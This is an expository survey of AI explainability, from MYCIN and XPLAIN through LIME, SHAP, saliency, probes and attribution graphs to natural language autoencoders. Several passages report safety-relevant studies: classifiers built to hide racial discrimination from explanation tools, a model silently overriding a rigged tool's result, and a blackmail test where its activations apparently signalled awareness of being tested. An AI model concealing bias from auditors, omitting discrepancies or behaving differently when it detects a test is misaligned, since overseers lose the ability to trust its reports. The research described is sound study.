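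1. A domain model lists causal facts. Low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous irregular heartbeat. High calcium and digitalis have the same effect.
2. A domain principle gives general advice. If some finding can cause a danger that the drug can also cause, check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present.
3. An automatic programmer matches the principle against the model. It finds that low potassium and high calcium both fit, and writes code to check for each.
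4. XPLAIN stores the principle and the facts that led to each piece of code.

When the finished program requests the patient's potassium level, the doctor can type "why" and get the full reasoning, which is that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same danger to the heart, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, the reply is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium, because the system keeps track of what it has already explained. Labels on the principles mark bookkeeping steps, so explanations for doctors can leave those steps out.

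This kind of explanation describes why a step is in the program, not what happens when the step runs. It is still a true record, because the facts it cites were used to generate the code. Wick and Thompson later went further and built explanations separately from the program's own line of reasoning. XPLAIN's weakness was that it depended on automatic programming, which was an unsolved problem. Swartout set aside several of the hard parts, such as choosing between ways to implement a step, and rebuilt major portions of the old advisor but not all of it.

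### The cost of knowledge and the trouble with names

NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN both gave better explanations because people had written more down, which takes a lot of work. Clancey reports that converting MYCIN's rules took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them, just to work out what the rules were for. He also warns that the approach may turn a specialist into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge". For some tasks, more work would not be enough. Nobody knows how to write rules that reliably recognise a bed in a photograph, so the hospital robot needs its neural network.

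Software can also learn the rules from examples. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes inductive logic programming, in which software searches for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose two patients react badly to a drug and a third does not, and only the first two have kidney disease. The software might propose that patients with kidney disease react badly to the drug. A doctor can read this rule and object that two patients are not much evidence. But somebody still has to supply terms such as "kidney disease", and the search cannot find a rule that needs a missing term.

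Names cause a less obvious problem. If a programmer replaced "burns" with "G17" throughout MYCIN, the program would run as before. The word helps only the reader, and only if the reader and the rule's author understand it the same way. One MYCIN question was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the rules that used the answer depended on everyone agreeing on what that meant. Users could type a question mark to get a clarification, if the author had written one. In Swartout's trials, a user was unsure whether "stable" kidney function could be abnormal.

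A term can also change its meaning as a rule collection grows. Clancey found that "significance" in MYCIN had come to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. The advice remained correct, but readers could easily misunderstand the rules. Clancey had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought it more accurate to call them representations of what three particular doctors knew.

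So readable symbols can produce the same false confidence as a persuasive heat map. With symbols, though, a reader can look up every rule that uses a term and check whether the uses agree.

### Justifications in modern logic

Čyras and colleagues sort explanations by the question they answer. Attributive explanations give the reasons for a system's outcome. Contrastive explanations give the reasons it did not produce a different outcome, or describe what would happen if the input changed. Actionable explanations describe what the user can change to get the desired result. MYCIN's WHY and HOW were attributive, while its reports of failed rules were a simple kind of contrastive explanation. In the research they reviewed, attributive explanations were widespread and actionable ones were still uncommon.

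Description logic is a family of formal languages for stating how categories relate to one another. It meets part of Clancey's complaint, since it makes authors write down facts such as "*E. coli* is a bacterium". A tiny collection might contain these statements:

1. Amoxicillin is a penicillin.
2. Every penicillin is an antibiotic.
3. Every antibiotic needs a prescription.
4. Amoxicillin is available as a syrup.

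It follows that amoxicillin needs a prescription. A justification for this conclusion is a set of statements that proves it and contains nothing superfluous. Here the justification is statements 1, 2 and 3, because the proof fails if any of them is removed and doesn't use statement 4.

If someone adds a fifth statement, that every penicillin needs a prescription, then statements 1 and 5 form a second justification. The first justification is longer but still minimal, because "minimal" means that it has no unnecessary members, not that it is the shortest. If the conclusion is wrong, an editor who sees only the first justification might delete statement 3 and find that the conclusion still follows. To remove the conclusion, the editor has to break both justifications.

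A justification identifies what the conclusion depends on but, unlike MYCIN's trace, does not report how the software found the proof. Two reasoning programs with quite different internal procedures should produce the same justifications for the same collection. Researchers have also applied such methods to trained models after translating them into logic.

People who maintain large medical vocabularies still use this kind of explanation. SNOMED CT, which health services in many countries use to code patient records, defines its concepts in a description logic so that software can work out which concepts fall under others. It has hundreds of thousands of concepts, and one careless definition can put a disease in the wrong category. Protégé, a free editor from Stanford for such vocabularies, lets the user click a question mark next to an inferred statement to see its justifications. Logical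 explanation probably works best in this setting, where the user is normally a specialist looking for a mistake.

### When the proof is too long to read

Constraint solvers search for a solution that meets a list of requirements. Recording every step of the search rarely produces a good explanation, because most steps are dead ends. Čyras and colleagues note that researchers had recognised this by the mid-1990s. Showing the smallest group of requirements that conflict is usually more helpful.

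Suppose the hospital gives its delivery robot four requirements: it must use the short corridor, anything in the short corridor must carry a pass, the robot carries no pass, and the samples must stay cold. No plan can satisfy all four because the first three conflict, although any two of them are compatible. The temperature of the samples is irrelevant. Identifying the three conflicting requirements gives an attributive explanation of the failure. Showing that a plan would be possible without any one of them gives what Čyras and colleagues class as a contrastive explanation. If the hospital has specified which requirements it is willing to change, the software can give an actionable answer, such as "give the robot a pass".

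A proof can be enormous even without the dead ends. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that however the whole numbers are coloured red or blue, some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, will have all three members the same colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. A computer can check it, which is a good reason to believe the result, but it is far too long for a person to read.

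Less extreme proofs can be made manageable by showing only part of them. MYCIN showed one rule at a time and let the doctor decide how far to trace the reasoning. Other systems skip the intermediate steps and show only the starting assumptions. In both cases, the part shown can leave out the step where the mistake is.

### Explaining exceptions and disagreements

Answer set programming is a way of writing down rules that have exceptions, as many practical rules do. Suppose a ward door opens for members of staff unless the system lists their badge as lost. If Ana is a member of staff and her badge is not listed as lost, the program concludes that the door opens for her. An answer set is a consistent collection of such conclusions that the rules support. A program can have several answer sets, or none.

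The door opens partly because nothing in the program shows that Ana has lost her badge. If a clerk adds that fact, the program no longer concludes that the door opens. In ordinary description logic, new statements can add conclusions but never remove them, so an explanation only needs to show a minimal set of statements that proves the result. This is not enough when rules have exceptions, because the door rule and Ana's job would open the door by themselves, but the door stays shut once the full program includes the lost badge. A satisfactory explanation also has to cover the possible exceptions and why they did or did not apply.

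Čyras and colleagues distinguish explaining why something is in an answer set from debugging, which deals with an unexpected answer set or the lack of one. A program whose only rule is "the door opens if nothing shows that it opens" has no answer set. If the door stays shut, the rule requires it to open, but if it opens, the rule no longer gives a reason for it to. Such a contradiction can be hard to find in a program with hundreds of rules. Some debugging tools narrow the search by asking the user which conclusions they expected.

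Argumentation handles conflict between reasons more directly. The program stores arguments and a list of which ones attack which. In the basic version, it accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments they attack, and then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected. It repeats these steps until nothing changes.

The hospital robot might have three arguments about its route:

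- A: Take the short corridor, because it is faster.
- B: The camera shows a bed in the short corridor. This attacks A.
- C: A porter has reported moving the bed since the camera image was taken. This attacks B.

Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it and rejects B. B was the only remaining attack on A, so the program accepts A and the robot takes the short corridor. If the porter's message turns out to have been about a different corridor, that is a new argument against C. The program then rejects C, accepts B again and rejects A, so the robot goes the long way round.

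The explanation can take the form of a conversation. A nurse who objects that there was a bed in the corridor gets C as the reply. This answers her objection directly, whereas she would have to search a complete trace for the relevant part. The reply is a contrastive explanation because it shows why the robot did not take the other route. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them, the basic method accepts neither, and the explanation is that the reasons conflict.

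Argumentation still requires the work of writing knowledge down. Somebody had to decide that a porter's message defeats an older camera image, and the acceptance procedure does not assess whether that decision was wise. But the decision is recorded in the list of attacks, so a nurse who has learned not to trust the porters' messages can point to the exact entry she disagrees with.

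## The sub-symbolic view: explanation as an analysis of a trained model

The most capable AI systems, including all the leading language models, learned what they do from data. They have no chain of inference to print, so an explanation has to start from the trained model. A readable program of the kind Rudin recommends may well be better for scoring loan applications on a dozen facts, but no such program translates a letter as well as a neural network.

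An analysis of a trained model can also reveal things its builders didn't know, whereas MYCIN's explanations could contain only what a specialist had put into the rules. When Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced the explanation method LIME in 2016, they demonstrated it on a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. LIME's explanation of one mistake highlighted the snow behind the animal. The researchers had deliberately introduced this flaw by training the classifier on wolves photographed in snow, but the program contained no rule about snow.

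Neural networks are also unusually easy to experiment on. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that researchers can intervene on a network's internal activity in ways that nobody can on a human brain. The doctors Clancey questioned often couldn't justify their own rules, and he couldn't remove one of a doctor's beliefs to see what changed, an experiment that takes seconds on a network.

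Researchers have used this access either to estimate how much each input contributed to an output or to analyze the network's components and find the intermediate steps that produced it.

### LIME and the local stand-in model

A network that classifies photographs may be far too complicated to describe as a whole, yet behave simply for small changes to one photograph. LIME describes only that small region. For the hospital robot's picture of the short corridor, which the network labelled "obstructed" with a score of 0.93, it would work like this:

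1. Divide the photograph into patches, say 50, each covering an area of similar colour.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its score for "obstructed".
4. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the original count for more.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up one number for each patch that is still visible.

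The numbers in the formula are the explanation. If the patches on the bed have large positive numbers and the rest are near zero, the bed raised the score. LIME finds the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² plus a penalty for complexity, where f is the network, z is an altered copy and π(z) is that copy's weight. The penalty keeps the formula short enough to read by limiting the number of patches in it.

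The method needs no access to the network's insides and works on text and loan records as well as images. But the user has to decide what counts as a patch and how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and different choices can give different explanations. Explanations can also differ between two runs with the same settings, because the copies are random. A straight-line formula can't represent a network that reacts to the bed only when the yellow sign is also visible.

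### Dividing the credit for a loan

LIME's formula does not guarantee that credit is divided fairly among inputs. To get this guarantee, researchers borrowed a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally.

Suppose a bank's model scores a loan application from two facts, the applicant's income and debt. With neither fact, the value is 0.2, the average score across applicants. With income alone it is 0.5, with debt alone 0.3, and with both 0.9. How much of the increase from 0.2 to 0.9 is due to income? The answer depends on which fact comes first, so Shapley's rule averages over the possible orders:

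| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debt first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

For any number of features n, the credit to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v is the value with only those features present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. When the model has two features, the fraction is always one half.

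This rule is attractive because it is the only one with four reasonable properties. The credits add up to the whole difference (0.45 + 0.25 = 0.9 − 0.2). Two features that always contribute equally get equal credit. A feature that never changes the value gets no credit. If a model's score is the sum of two smaller models' scores, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in those two models.

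In this example, income adds 0.3 by itself and debt adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 of the increase appears only when the model has both. Shapley's rule splits this joint effect evenly, adding 0.15 to each credit. An applicant who sees "income 0.45, debt 0.25" can't tell that part of each credit depends on the other fact.

Thirty features have more than a billion possible subsets, too many to try for every applicant. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. They also showed that LIME and several other methods all explain an output as a sum of credits, and that LIME's formula produces Shapley values with a particular choice of weights. Later versions calculate the values exactly and quickly for models made of decision trees.

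Defining "without income" is harder, because the bank's model can't run on an empty field. SHAP fills the gap with values from other applicants, and there are two ways to choose them. Suppose the model uses only income, but the record also contains a postcode that reveals the income exactly. The average score is again 0.2, and this applicant scores 0.9. If SHAP takes the missing income from applicants with the same postcode, the postcode alone gives 0.9, so the two features split the difference of 0.7 equally and each receives 0.35. If SHAP takes it from random applicants, the postcode has no effect on the score and income receives the full 0.7.

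The random method gives the better description of the model, which never uses the postcode. Someone investigating discrimination might still want the other method's answer, because it shows what information the postcode carries. Random filling also creates applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and a dishonest company can exploit this. In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, including one of LIME's inventors, built classifiers that discriminated by race on realistic records but switched to a harmless feature whenever a record looked artificial. Because LIME and SHAP test a model largely on artificial records, they often reported the harmless feature as the important one. Logicians have separately objected that Shapley scores can disagree with strict logical relevance.

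### Gradients and counterfactuals

If researchers can look inside the network, they can calculate its gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each input would change the output. For a photograph, this gives one number per pixel, and displaying the numbers as colours produces a heat map, also called a saliency map. Calculating the gradient takes a single pass backwards through the network, compared with the thousand runs LIME needs.

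A gradient can be zero for an input that matters. Suppose a model's score rises with income up to £40,000 and then levels off. For an applicant who earns £60,000, the gradient is zero because a slightly different income wouldn't change the score, even though income is the reason the score is high. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an income of zero, to the real value. Like Shapley values, the resulting credits add up to the difference between the baseline score and the actual score. But they depend on the baseline, which somebody has to choose. If it is a black image, a black pixel gets no credit, even when the network is reacting to the bed's black frame.

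Layerwise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed, until it reaches the pixels.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an application that would have altered the decision, rather than dividing credit for the decision among the inputs. Software searches for this change, and the applicant learns, for example, that an income of £32,000 would have been enough. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in 2017 as a way for companies to explain automated decisions without disclosing how their models work. Usually many changes would alter the decision, and the smallest may be one the applicant can't make, such as being five years younger.

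### Heat maps that ignored the network

By 2018 saliency maps were the dominant way to explain image classifiers, and people judged them mostly by whether they looked sensible. Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues checked whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a bird might be labeled "truck".

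The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Two other methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the upper layers. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any learning. An engineer who applied one of these two methods to the robot's camera would see an outline of the bed and might conclude that the network had recognised it.

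Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of tasks had influenced the test's result. In a picture with one object on a plain background, a map of a good network and a map of a random one may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. Some of the original conclusions no longer held on simple tasks that Yona and Greenfeld designed. Alexander Binder and colleagues added in 2023 that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and the strongest signals from those layers still tend to dominate the output. A correct map should therefore keep part of its old shape. These replies weaken the test as a way of ranking methods, but they don't justify trusting a map because it outlines the right object, which is the habit the test was originally meant to challenge.

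*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, proves a more general result. It covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose credits add up to the whole difference in the score and combine linearly, as Shapley values do. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than guessing on some questions people commonly use them to answer, such as whether raising a feature a little would raise the output.

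Suppose two banks score applicants by income alone. Both have an average score of 0.2 and give an applicant on £40,000 a score of 0.7, so income gets a credit of +0.5 at each. Just above £40,000, the score rises at the first bank but dips at the second, perhaps because the second bank's training data contained few people in that range. The credit is the same at both banks, so the applicant can't use it to learn whether a small raise would help.

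The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in real models. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, whose components don't have to sum to a particular total and which gives the right answer for a small enough raise. A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that a Shapley value was only meant to divide up a difference from the average. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. For the loan applicant, that means running the model again with a slightly higher income.

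### Looking for information inside the network

All these methods relate a network's inputs to its output without examining what happens in between. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of a network's internal workings from saliency methods, which were increasingly doubted.

Researchers study the network's activations, which are the numbers it calculates while processing a particular input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a long list of activations for each token at each of its layers.

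A probe tests whether a network's activations contain particular information. To test the robot's network for information about beds, an engineer collects its activations for 1,000 photographs, labels each photograph "bed" or "no bed", and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier does well on new photographs, the activations contain information about whether a bed is present.

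Language-processing researchers used probes widely from about 2016, mostly to look for grammar inside language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how, without proper experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, so researchers began using simpler probes and comparing results with a baseline, such as a probe trained on meaningless labels.

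Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. In the hospital where staff put a yellow sign beside every parked bed, a probe might find both the bed and the sign in the activations, although only the sign affects the output. An engineer can test for this by changing the activations directly. In activation patching, the engineer runs the network on two photographs of the same bed, one with the sign, which the network labels "obstructed", and one without it, which the network labels "clear". The engineer then reruns the network on the photograph without the sign, but overwrites one group of activations with the values from the other run. If the label flips to "obstructed", that group carries the information that made the difference. Repeating this for each part of the network shows where the sign has its effect.

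Interventions can mislead too. If an engineer disables a part and the output does not change, another part may be compensating for it. A patched network may also be in a state that no real photograph would produce.

One of the best-known findings is the induction head. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the sequence ABABA, a model predicts B, and a pair of heads working together accounts for much of this prediction. In effect, they find an earlier A, identify the token that followed it, and raise that token's score. Saphra and Wiegreffe use this example to show how demanding a complete explanation would be, since it would also have to cover how the model recognizes the text as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to producing another.

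### Features in place of neurons

The obvious parts to study are single neurons, the units whose activations the network calculates. Many respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what each one represents. A common theory is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of neuron activations instead of its own neuron.

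Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose a bed produces the activations (1, 0), a yellow sign (−0.5, 0.87) and sunlight (−0.5, −0.87), which are directions 120 degrees apart. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it has no simple label, but each concept can still be recovered from the two activations together. This works as long as few concepts occur at once. If a sunlit corridor contained both a bed and a yellow sign, the activations would add up to (0, 0), and none of the three could be detected.

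A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover such directions. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list of "features", then rebuilds the original activations from those. Training penalises reconstruction errors and having many features active at once, so only a few are active for any input. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name. To check the name, they can turn the feature up or down and see whether the output changes accordingly, a procedure called steering.

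In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to explain an odd behaviour of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

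They traced the drop to attention. Features that detect harm combined with a feature related to refusal to reduce how much certain heads drew on the correct answer. Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93%, recovering 44.9 of the 51.9 points lost, so that feature accounted for about 87% of the effect. Few explanations of a neural network include such a clear figure, though it applies only to short questions with two options and one type of threat. Measuring what share of the model's behaviour any feature explains in an ordinary conversation would be much harder.

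Sparse autoencoders also have practical drawbacks. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, write that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, and that many features concern syntax or the wording of a reply. They tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before looking for features. In one test, a model wrongly replied that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The usual features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an investigator would want to know. A language model judged the averaged features to be the more complete description of a turn in 77% of cases. But they were worse for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for the usual features.

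In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after finding that simple probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early, and that people who use learned features end up studying a stand-in for the model.

Tigges and colleagues worked with an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each run raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so the model seems to rely mostly on a small number of strong activations. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. To test a description, they removed the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that another model had simulated from the description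 alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If that result holds for other models, it would remove one of the main reasons for using sparse autoencoders, but the descriptions work less well when a neuron isn't firing strongly.

### Attribution graphs

Knowing what the parts are still leaves the question of how they work together on a particular input. An attribution graph is a diagram of this, with features as points and their influences on one another as arrows. Researchers build one in roughly five steps:

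1. Train a set of readable features that can stand in for parts of the network's own calculation.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record which features are active.
3. Estimate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. If a feature has a strength of 2.0 and the link to a later feature has a weight of 0.3, the contribution is 0.6.
4. Work backwards from the output and delete the weak links until the graph is small enough to read.
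5. Turn some of the features up or down in the real model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A reader couldn't tell from the reply alone whether Claude had ignored the tool's result, corrected it, or never taken it in.

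In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" is active while the model processes the question, before it uses the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" is active on the tool's output. Both have arrows to the final answer, and the arrow from the "ends in 91" feature is stronger. So the model had already computed an answer, and that answer outweighed the tool's.

Such graphs are not always this clear. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features never capture the whole calculation, so the graphs also contain points labelled as errors, which stand for whatever the features missed. An important step can be hidden in one of these points.

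### From mechanisms to translations

Lindsey has since taken a more modest position on how far this research can go. Writing on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team is now concentrating on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

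Part of the reason is urgency. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning models write out before answering, and Lindsey reports that this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out any reasoning. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results.

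Anthropic's researchers published two methods of translation in 2026. The Jacobian lens converts the activations at a middle layer into a list of words. It calculates how small changes at that layer affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. The average gives one fixed conversion table per layer, which researchers can apply to any activations from that layer. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* summarises the main finding as a small "workspace" of concepts that the model can put into words and uses to reason over several steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, later improved the readings by sorting the activations into clusters and discarding those that added mostly noise.

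Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describe a model's activations in whole paragraphs. Earlier methods such as *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer questions about activations, which requires examples with known answers. Natural language autoencoders don't need such examples. They use two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of a list of activations, and the reconstructor predicts the original activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for a small ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activations h and the reconstruction ĥ.

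The reasoning is that if another model can recover the activations from a description, the description must contain the information in them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The training doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. But when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

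Such descriptions helped researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written entirely in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. That gave the researchers reason to suspect the training data, which a heat map over the user's message would not have done as directly. They found prompts there that somebody had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language.

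The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", Claude normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the line break already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Claude then tended to end the second line with "mouse" or "house", although this worked only about half the time and some verses came out garbled.

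The descriptions also contain many false claims. Given a text on Korean historical records, for example, the system named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstructor's output more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to be used to check individual claims.

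Readers can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself, but not its claims about the model's internal state, which matter most for safety. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and didn't take it. Its written reasoning never suggested that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a "constructed scenario". Because such references can't be checked directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared how often they appeared in different settings. They were more common in tests than in real use, where they appeared in 2 of 50 coding sessions, both about designing tests. They also became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions reflect something real across many conversations, but much weaker evidence that any single sentence is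 true. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this type, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Three communities in one tradition

Researchers who study trained models have also divided into groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the history of two groups that study language models. A third, older group worked on heat maps for images, a method known as saliency. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that in 2020 machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency. At a leading machine-learning conference that year, over three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any language-processing conference.

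Meanwhile, researchers in language processing had been examining the internals of their models since about 2016, using probes, attention patterns and studies of single neurons, and had had their own workshop since 2018. Olah's circle started with image models, where analysing a network's internals was a departure from earlier work, and moved to language models in 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the circle's goals and methods in language continued an existing field whose work its members mostly didn't know.

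Many of the newcomers came from outside the discipline, drawn by the argument that advanced AI could threaten human existence and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would help make AI more powerful. When the newcomers began submitting papers to conferences, language-processing researchers complained that they were reinventing established tools. The newcomers replied, according to *Unboxing the Black Box*, that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight. The complaint was partly justified. A popular guide for newcomers credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two other teams had used it in 2020. The same guide classed patching as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as not mechanistic.

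By 2024 the word "mechanistic" could mean the discovery of causal steps, any study of a model's internals, the work of one particular community, or interpretability research in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that many language-processing researchers took up the label because the newer community had attracted the money, students and attention. Joint work has become more common since then. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), researchers from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern set out a common list of unsolved problems.

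The methods have also been converging, although Olah's term "mechanistic interpretability" once marked a break with techniques like heat maps and layerwise relevance propagation. Attribution graphs use gradients to estimate how features inside the network affect one another, applying the calculation behind a heat map to the network's interior. The improved Jacobian lens uses layerwise relevance propagation, which was published in 2015 as a way to explain image classifiers.

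In 2025, Shichang Zhang, Tessa Han and colleagues proposed a formal unification of three research areas, which attribute a model's output to its inputs, to examples in its training data, and to components of the network. They argue that all three rely on the same few techniques: removing something and seeing what changes, following the gradient, or fitting a simple formula to the results. Others look for common ground in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complicated one.

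If crediting a component is the same calculation as crediting an input, it should have the same weaknesses. A score that divides an output among a network's attention heads predicts the effect of a small change no better than one that divides it between income and debt. Mechanistic researchers are partly protected because they more often change the component and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same test to anyone who uses feature attribution.

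## The agent-based view: explanation by goals, beliefs and preferences

People explain one another's actions mostly by what someone wanted, believed and preferred. Researchers who explain agents argue that a system that acts should explain its actions in the same terms, because its users already know how to interpret them. A rule trace or a heat map instead describes how a program reached its output.

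Such an answer also helps people predict what the system will do. If the nurse learns that the hospital robot has to deliver its samples by ten and has recorded a bed in the short corridor, she can predict that it will take that corridor once someone moves the bed. She doesn't need to know how the software works, and the answer would still hold if engineers replaced the robot's route-finding program with a faster one.

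### How people explain what someone did

Malle, Knobe and Nelson's *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007) sets out and tests a theory that people explain intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. In "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well", the final clause gives Anne's reason, which she had in mind when she decided to study. In "Anne was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well", the same clause gives a cause, which affected her without any decision on her part.

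When people explain an action by giving a reason, they assume that the agent was aware of that reason. Ben's help with painting Anne's room can't be her reason for inviting him to dinner if she didn't know he had helped. People also assume that the action was rational, given what the agent wanted and believed. Someone who wants to get fit and believes that running will do it has a reason to run. The belief doesn't have to be true, so a robot's mistaken belief that a bed is in its way can explain why it makes a detour.

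Sometimes people go further back and explain where the reasons came from, which Malle and colleagues call a causal history explanation. For example, someone might say that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy, although Kim did not think "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote". Much of what researchers learn by analysing a trained network would count as causal history when the network is part of an agent. If the robot's camera network mistakes sunlight for a bed, the sunlight explains how a false belief got into the robot's records, but it is not the robot's reason for the detour.

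Knobe and Malle write that people most often explain intentional behaviour by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings". A valuing is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as liking snow.

Malle and Maartje de Graaf, who studies how people interact with robots, extended this theory to machines. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) summarises their argument that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the framework they use for human behaviour. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (Thellman and de Graaf) cites evidence that people spontaneously explain robots' behaviour in this way. That doesn't show that people think robots have minds, and *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) points out that de Graaf and Malle's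 study of verbal explanations did not explicitly aim to find out whether they do. The case for explaining robots in these terms depends only on whether listeners draw the right conclusions, whatever they believe about robots' minds.

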